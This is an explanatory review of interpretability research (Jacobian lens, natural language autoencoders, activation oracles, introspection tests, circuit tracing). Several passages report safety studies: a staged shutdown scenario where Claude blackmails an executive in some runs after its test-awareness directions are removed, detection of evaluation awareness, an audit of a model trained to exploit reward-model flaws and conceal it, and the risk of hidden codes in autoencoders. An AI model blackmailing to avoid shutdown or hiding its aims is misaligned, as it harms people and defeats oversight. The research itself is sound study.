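In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noise. From about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, they contain concepts that may appear in neither the prompt nor the response. In the last few layers, they show the token that the model is about to output.

The researchers told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then to "seven". In the final layers they switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

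The noise in the early layers may come from the lens, because a single average matrix could be a poor substitute for so many remaining layers. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the model itself also changes at about this depth. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The early layers could still contain concepts that the lens misses.

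### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee and colleagues used a swap to test whether a model answers a question in two steps or through a stored direct link. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the answer changed to "6", the number of legs on an ant. A direct link from the prompt to "8" would not explain this change, so the result is good evidence that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

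The model seems to use the intermediate concept, here the animal, before it computes the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" could also change the answer if the direction for "spider" contained a bit of "8" and the direction for "ant" a bit of "6". But then swapping the animals should start to work at the same depth as swapping the numbers directly. On a larger set of such prompts, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth.

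An interpretability researcher who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request also considered this explanation unlikely. But when the reviewer tested the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts, which makes the explanation harder to dismiss for those prompts.

Another experiment avoids the problem because the swap changes a word other than the one swapped in. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with a line ending in "the coming fight". The J-lens already listed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, which means the model had used the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

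### A sum in three steps

Arithmetic problems can be used to check the order of the steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any intermediate steps. At the last position, the first intermediate result, 21, reaches the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way through the model. The next, 42, does so at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

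The researchers confirmed these depths with a method that doesn't use the lens. They took the average activation for sums whose first step gives a number other than 21, subtracted the average for sums whose first step gives 21, and added the difference to the stream at a single layer. This changed the answer at around 71% of the depth, but not at much earlier or later layers. The same procedure worked at around 79% for the second result and only in the last few layers for the third.

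Swapping concepts in Sonnet 4.5's vectors while it calculated 21 × 2 + 7 showed how it used each number. Replacing the intermediate result, 42, with 63 made 70 the most likely answer, because the model still had to add 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the most likely answer, because the model still had to double the number and add 7. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7, so the model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into one concept.

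Swapping the 4 or the 17, however, had almost no effect. The model apparently does the first addition in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture. The readings show that the model arrived at 21, but not how.

### How often do swaps work?

Because striking examples may not be typical, the researchers also tested 50 two-step factual prompts. For each, they replaced the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind and checked whether the answer matching the new concept became the most likely token. It did in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

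A further test checked whether different questions use the same direction. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way each time changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for number words.

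Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the readings. The researchers suggest that swaps of number words may have failed because the model handles small numbers in some other way, or because it represents them along directions that don't match the words "three" or "four". Either way, a failed swap doesn't show that the model skipped the step.

### A small part with much of the influence

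A vocabulary has more tokens than a vector has numbers, so the J-lens directions together can rebuild almost any vector. To separate what the lens captures from everything else, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, usually up to 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. The J-space part of an activation is the vector in this set closest to the activation, and the remainder is the part outside the J-space.

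In the layers where the readings make sense, about 25 directions are active at a typical position. They account for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

The researchers then tested which part matters for reasoning. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a probe for each intermediate concept from the average activation over other prompts that imply it, without using the lens. They split each probe into its J-space part, which held about 10 to 15% of the variation, and the rest. Then they swapped concepts using one part at a time.

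| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

Changing the part outside the J-space can cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. This accounts for most of the 28%. When the researchers prevented it by clamping the relevant J-space amounts to their values from the normal run, the effect nearly disappeared (last row).

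The J-space thus has far more influence on these answers than its size suggests. This is partly because the researchers chose the lens's directions for their effect on the output, but that alone doesn't explain why a direction for the word "China" should change an answer about China's capital or currency. The test covers only two-step factual questions whose intermediate concepts the researchers already knew, so it can't show that all reasoning works this way.

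### When a readable concept has no effect

Many tasks don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

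The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all these tasks. Like a probe, a J-lens reading can therefore show a concept that the model isn't using for the task, and only by intervening can researchers test whether the model is using it.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. In the line-breaking task, the model has to track how many characters a line contains, but no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model uses the character count in all three cases, but the count is available in the J-space only when a question requires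 it.

To test more broadly what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5. On school math problems, it lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

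The experiment removed ten directions at a time, and the boundary between damaged and undamaged tasks doesn't match an ordinary idea of what is difficult. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), therefore goes too far when it describes the experiment as deleting the J-space entirely and says that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The paper itself calls the undamaged tasks "automatic", but the researchers say they can't predict which tasks these will be, so for now the word mostly means that a task was undamaged.

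### Does the model know it is being tested?

The J-lens can also reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the readings included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It also wrote that the situation was a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%.

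This suggests that recognizing the test contributed to the good behavior, although the model still declined in most runs. The reviewer proposed a simpler explanation. Removing these directions makes the model less likely to write words like "test", and a model that hasn't written that it is being tested may then behave differently. In that case, the written text would matter more than any silent recognition. The reviewer still expects some real effect but considers experiments with long generated responses less reliable than the swaps that change a single answer.

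### What outside researchers found

The reviewer's team built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts and reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26. These results make it unlikely that the readings are specific to Claude, though the Gemma readings alone don't show that the model used the concept of a spider.

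Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". In the Qwen experiments, these tokens appeared in the readings for ambiguous text, for example after a line that could be either prose or a song. When the team steered the activations away from them, the model seemed to get worse at working out the context. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that a J-lens may reveal what kind of processing a model is doing as well as which facts it is using. It also shows how much the readings depend on which words or phrases are single tokens.

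Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes in the brain work separately, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, find many parallels between this workspace and the J-space in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The J-space holds little at a time, many parts of the model read from it and write to it, and routine processing largely bypasses it. They see some ingredients of consciousness in this, while Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

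They also point out differences from the brain. Signals in the brain travel in loops that can sustain a thought, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers once. The brain's workspace probably relies on specialized neurons, but the J-space consists of directions encoded in the same numbers as everything else. They also thought 25 concepts was a lot, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four items.

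Later experiments reduced this last difference. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readings contained only about six of them at a time, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of animals, the readings contained nearly all the animal words after the first few items, including many that the model hadn't read yet. So the 25 active directions often represent one broad idea, such as "animals", rather than 25 separate ones.

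### What the word lists leave out

The J-lens can only name concepts that have their own token. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, and averaged the model's activations just before it. When they swapped the resulting direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer changed from "Russian" to "German". Using the ordinary J-lens to swap the names' first fragments didn't work. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, and researchers have to choose its words in advance.

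Even in the middle layers, some readings make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content they fail to recognize. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

A ranked list also doesn't show how its concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs, or to a question about whether they do. The reviewer makes the related point that the J-lens mainly shows which intermediate results a model has stored, and shows little about how the model calculated them.

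## Can a second model translate the vectors into sentences?

The Jacobian lens's word lists leave out the relations between concepts. Sentences can express those relations, so several research groups have trained language models to take in an activation and describe it in prose. The most developed method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced it.

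### From a vector to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into a vector:

z = V(h),  ĥ = R(z).

Training tries to make ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction, as small as possible.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains one placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with h, much as a soft prompt inserts vectors that don't correspond to words. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text without access to the original prompt. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one h came from. It processes the description, and a learned matrix and offset convert the reconstructor's vector at the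 last position into ĥ.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense in this setup, because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of an embedding. To give training a better starting point, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess which features a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

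Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into vectors with smaller errors. The reconstructor learns from the same pairs of texts and activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start. Training does not directly reward a description for being true.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

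FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor had an error of 0.15, for example, the FVE would be 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8, each at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

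### What the descriptions revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions also became more informative as the FVE rose, using five sets of questions with known answers. Performance improved on all five, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five sets. The tests therefore show that the descriptions contain information, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the prompt would miss.

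One case study examined an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model later used and almost never named others.

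The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, so they searched the training data and found some. Finding them is a good independent check on the general finding, because the examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. It doesn't confirm every sentence in the descriptions, such as the suggestion that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker.

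An NLA also lets researchers intervene on a model by editing text. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did.

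Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading, in which adding the vector works like adding a statement to the prompt that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the edited content can affect the choice, but not that the original state was a belief.

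The same disagreement applies to tests of whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would produce the same pattern. The descriptions can also miss awareness, as in a blackmail scenario where they showed none even at tokens next to the model's written statement that it was being tested.

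### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help in practice, using a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. They had then taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide what it was doing. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the odd behaviors.

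Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. Most audits still failed with an NLA. The researchers had also started the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The descriptions also varied by layer. Just before the middle of the model, they mentioned reward-model flaws, but two-thirds of the way through they named only individual habits.

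### Models that answer questions about activations

NLAs build on earlier ways to get prose from activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, by jaisood, describes two from 2024, Patchscopes and LatentQA. Patchscopes copies an activation into a run on a different prompt, which researchers design to draw out an explanation. LatentQA trains a second model to answer open-ended questions about activations.

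*Activation Oracles* (2025) extended the question-answering approach to about a million training examples with known answers. Some ask about a system prompt that the oracle can't see, others require a yes or no, and others ask for the tokens before or after the activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation h to the stream r at a placeholder token, rescaled to the stream's own length:

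new r = r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖.

Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took about 580 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on 16 GPUs. An NLA is also slow to use because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation.

Researchers can ask an oracle about exactly what interests them, but the oracle can base a guess on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, and when they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10%. An NLA receives no question, so its references to Russian are stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" would be. *Building Better Activation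 Oracles* (2026) also lists hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' problems, and proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions as a partial remedy.

### Can a model describe its own states?

If a trained copy can describe a model's activations, the model itself might be able to describe them without extra training. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding the vector for a known concept, such as text in all capitals, to a Claude model's activations. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" this way and checked whether it reported one, including in control trials where nothing was injected.

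Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In successful trials, the model reported an injected thought immediately, before the concept appeared in its own text, so it could not have inferred the injection from what it had written. The vector for capital letters also has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so it is hard to explain the report as the vector pushing related words into the response. However, Lindsey warns that details such as the thought being "overly intense" may be embellishments that the instructions encouraged.

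The control trials don't rule out the possibility that a strong added vector makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. But a study by Godet, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found above-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer. Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that these models' logits can show that they detected an injection even when their sampled responses deny it.

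It is less clear what the models detect. *Latent Introspection* describes a study in which models couldn't reliably distinguish an injection from a comparable change to the input text, which suggests that they can detect something unusual but not identify its source. Training can improve the reports considerably. In an experiment cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% for concepts the model had not been trained on. But these experiments test whether a model can report one strong, artificial change, which is much easier than describing the many steps that normally lead to an answer.

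### What a good reconstruction proves

A high FVE shows that the description carries information about the vector, but Šekrst and Geld explain why it doesn't show that every sentence in the description is true. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs at words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to reconstruct the vector. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. Researchers could use an intervention to distinguish the two claims, because they predict different changes in the model's behavior.

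*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests this dependence by reversing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. It describes cases where the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

The score can also ignore true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this for vectors of length 1, which is how NLAs represent activations. The lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve with a given description is

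2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that receive that description. Take four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out half of them, but the remaining two average to (0, 0). The lowest possible error is therefore 2, the same as with no description at all, and training has no reason to favor this correct and useful statement.

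The clearest evidence comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), which tested the effect of changing the guesses in the warm start. An NLA that began with entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, but 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. Much of what makes ordinary NLA descriptions believable therefore seems to come from Claude's guesses in the warm start rather than from the reconstruction test.

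### Plausible details that aren't there

NLAs often invent details. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several token positions were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

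In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of claims. For a text about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different names, all wrong. These percentages measure only whether the source text supports a claim, so a correct claim about the model's own processing could count as unsupported. A judge model using the same descriptions chose the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time, so the descriptions also contained useful information.

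Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a judge model could use an NLA's description to pick out the true account of a conversation. The judge did well when the false accounts came from other conversations, but the description helped little when they differed from the true one in only one or two claims. In that harder test, replacing an unrelated description with the NLA's moved the judge's score 12% of the way to perfect for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. Giving the judge the conversation itself moved its score 92 to 100% of the way on the Qwen conversations.

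One possible remedy is to reward accuracy directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested an added reward for claims that another model could verify. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague, but using it only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail. The reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text, whereas researchers need NLAs mainly for claims that can't be checked that way.

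### Guessing from the prompt

The verbalizer doesn't see the prompt, but the activation contains a lot of information about it. The verbalizer could therefore infer roughly what the text was about and guess what a model would probably think of it. The resulting description would sound like a report on the model's processing but give no information beyond what was in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls a version of this problem text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to methods that describe activations in prose.

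Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an NLA can't copy a long text in full, because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens. But they found some copied sentences, and accept that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that go beyond the activation.

A stronger test uses information that isn't in the prompt. Researchers have fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without saying it. Versions with different secrets can receive the same prompt, so a verbalizer can't get the word from the prompt alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned versions and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most versions, so NLAs can recover at least some information from the vector itself.

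Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with ordinary text. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language, age group or historical period from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions brought out information that the model had represented but couldn't reliably report. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so the information could also be recovered without the descriptions.

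NLAs did worse on a question closer to why a prompt leads to a particular response. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and reran each question without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe on Qwen's activations was then given pairs of cases, and it correctly identified the one in which the hint had caused the answer 72 to 73% of the time. For Gemma, a probe did so 76 and 87% of the time on the two sets of questions. Yet none of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

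Denamganaï examined only one token position, so descriptions at other positions might have mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran their own hint test, and neither longer training nor better NLA designs improved the results much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that some of this information is present but missing from the descriptions. Even a description that mentions the hint might not show whether it affected the answer, since jaisood found that NLA descriptions can name an influence without indicating whether it changed the outcome.

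### Words that work as a code

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that people misread. If the verbalizer always wrote "Russian" for Arabic and "Arabic" for Russian, the reconstructor could learn to switch them back. Denamganaï proves that any such consistent relabeling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, provided the reconstructor reverses it.

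Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, changing the order of their snippets and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording or word order unlikely. Codes are still a risk, because in some early runs without the warm start the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Paraphrasing and translation also can't expose a code like the one that switches "Russian" and "Arabic", since a good paraphrase or translation keeps the false meaning.

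In a different check, Denamganaï ran each NLA's descriptions through the other NLA's reconstructor, which had never trained with the verbalizer that wrote them. For Qwen's descriptions, the outside reconstructor was about as good at recognizing true accounts as Qwen's own. For Gemma's, the outside reconstructor did worse by about 12 percentage points of the gap to a perfect score when the true account kept its original wording, but better when the account was paraphrased. Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor may therefore share some private conventions. Such conventions don't explain why the descriptions are so poor at separating true details from false ones, because Qwen's descriptions had the same weakness without any sign of them.

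## Can the steps from prompt to answer be traced?

Word lists and written descriptions explain one vector at a time. To explain how one vector leads to the next, researchers look for circuits, sets of components and connections that carry out an identifiable part of the calculation. In the modular-addition network, a single circuit did the whole calculation. Each circuit in a language model handles only a narrow task, and the best-known early ones consist of attention heads.

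### Two heads that continue a pattern

If a text mentions "Sally Finch" and later "Sally" again, "Finch" is a good guess for the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines the pair of attention heads that makes such guesses and represents the pattern as A B … A → B.

The first head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token to the position after it. The residual stream at B then also includes the information that the previous token was A. The second head, called the induction head, acts at the second A. Its query matches the keys of positions that come right after an A, so the head attends to B and copies it, raising B's logit. Because the second head uses the first head's output, the circuit requires at least two layers. The same team had earlier found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer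 models.

The circuit works for any A and B, even tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and make the model more likely to predict it next. Researchers can run this test on a model of any size, but a head in a large model could pass it without using the two-head mechanism.

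Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, if heads that match similar tokens are counted along with those that match identical ones. In-context learning here means that models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. In the 34 models they followed through training, this ability improved suddenly just as induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they describe the evidence as mainly correlational.

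### Who gets the drink?

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

A simple method would be to find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Three main groups of heads do roughly this:

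- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat.
- **S-inhibition heads** act at the last word. They pick up this record and change the queries of the next group so that it attends less to "John", the subject (S).
- **Name-mover heads** also act at the last word. They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

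The researchers found these heads by working backward from the logits with a method called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the component they were studying. If the replacement narrowed the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", the route mattered. They also calculated what each name-mover head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

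The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Most heads matter at only one position, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a position. Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit could do the task alone, whether it left out any relevant heads and whether it included any unnecessary ones. It did most of the task and scored much better than a simpler version, but it failed the hardest tests.

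Backup heads made the tracing harder. They normally don't copy the name, but they start to when researchers remove the name-mover heads, so an ablation changes the mechanism it is supposed to measure. Other heads make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these keep the model from being too confident.

The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward networks. Removing any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why these networks were hard to include. An SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that includes them all becomes too large to read. Transcoders avoid this by replacing the whole feed-forward network with a few active features.

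### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a method based on transcoders for tracing the answer to a single prompt. The method produces an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. The graph's arrows show how much each node adds to later ones.

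The researchers start by replacing the feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The substitute for the output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. In a smaller model with 18 layers, this design cut the average route from prompt to answer to 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer. The shorter routes are easier to read but may skip real steps. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

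The features only approximate the networks' outputs, so the researchers add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the real output minus the approximation. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but including them makes the calculation for this prompt give exactly the original result. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the features work the way the model does.

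Next, the researchers record the attention weights and the normalization divisors from the original run and hold them fixed. The effect of one feature s on a later feature t is then a simple product,

effect of s on t = a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the combined strength of all the direct routes from s to t. Adding up the arrows that enter a feature gives its input before the threshold that decides whether it fires.

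For the "web legs" model, such a graph has the model's one neuron in place of a feature. The attention weights stay fixed at 0.80 for "web" and 0.20 for "legs". "Web" adds 0.80 to the neuron's input, "legs" adds 1.20, and the bias of −1.5 brings the total to 0.5. The neuron then adds 1.00 to the logit of "8". "Web" also adds 0.80 to that logit through the attention head, bypassing the neuron, so the graph has two routes from "web" to "8". It doesn't show why "web" received an attention weight of 0.80 when "ant" in the same place would have received only 0.20.

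A graph for a real model can have millions of arrows even when the prompt is short, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the answer. They put the sizes of the arrows, ignoring their signs, into a matrix A, scaled so that the arrows entering each node add up to 1. The total influence along all routes is then

A + A² + A³ + …,

where A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three, and so on. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the behavior explained. The result still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

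To make the graph readable, people then group features that do the same job. For a prompt asking for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the answer, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried could handle all the cases they needed.

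All of this describes a substitute for the model, so the last step is to change a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that favor naming a capital. Together, these activate features that favor "Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" directly to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

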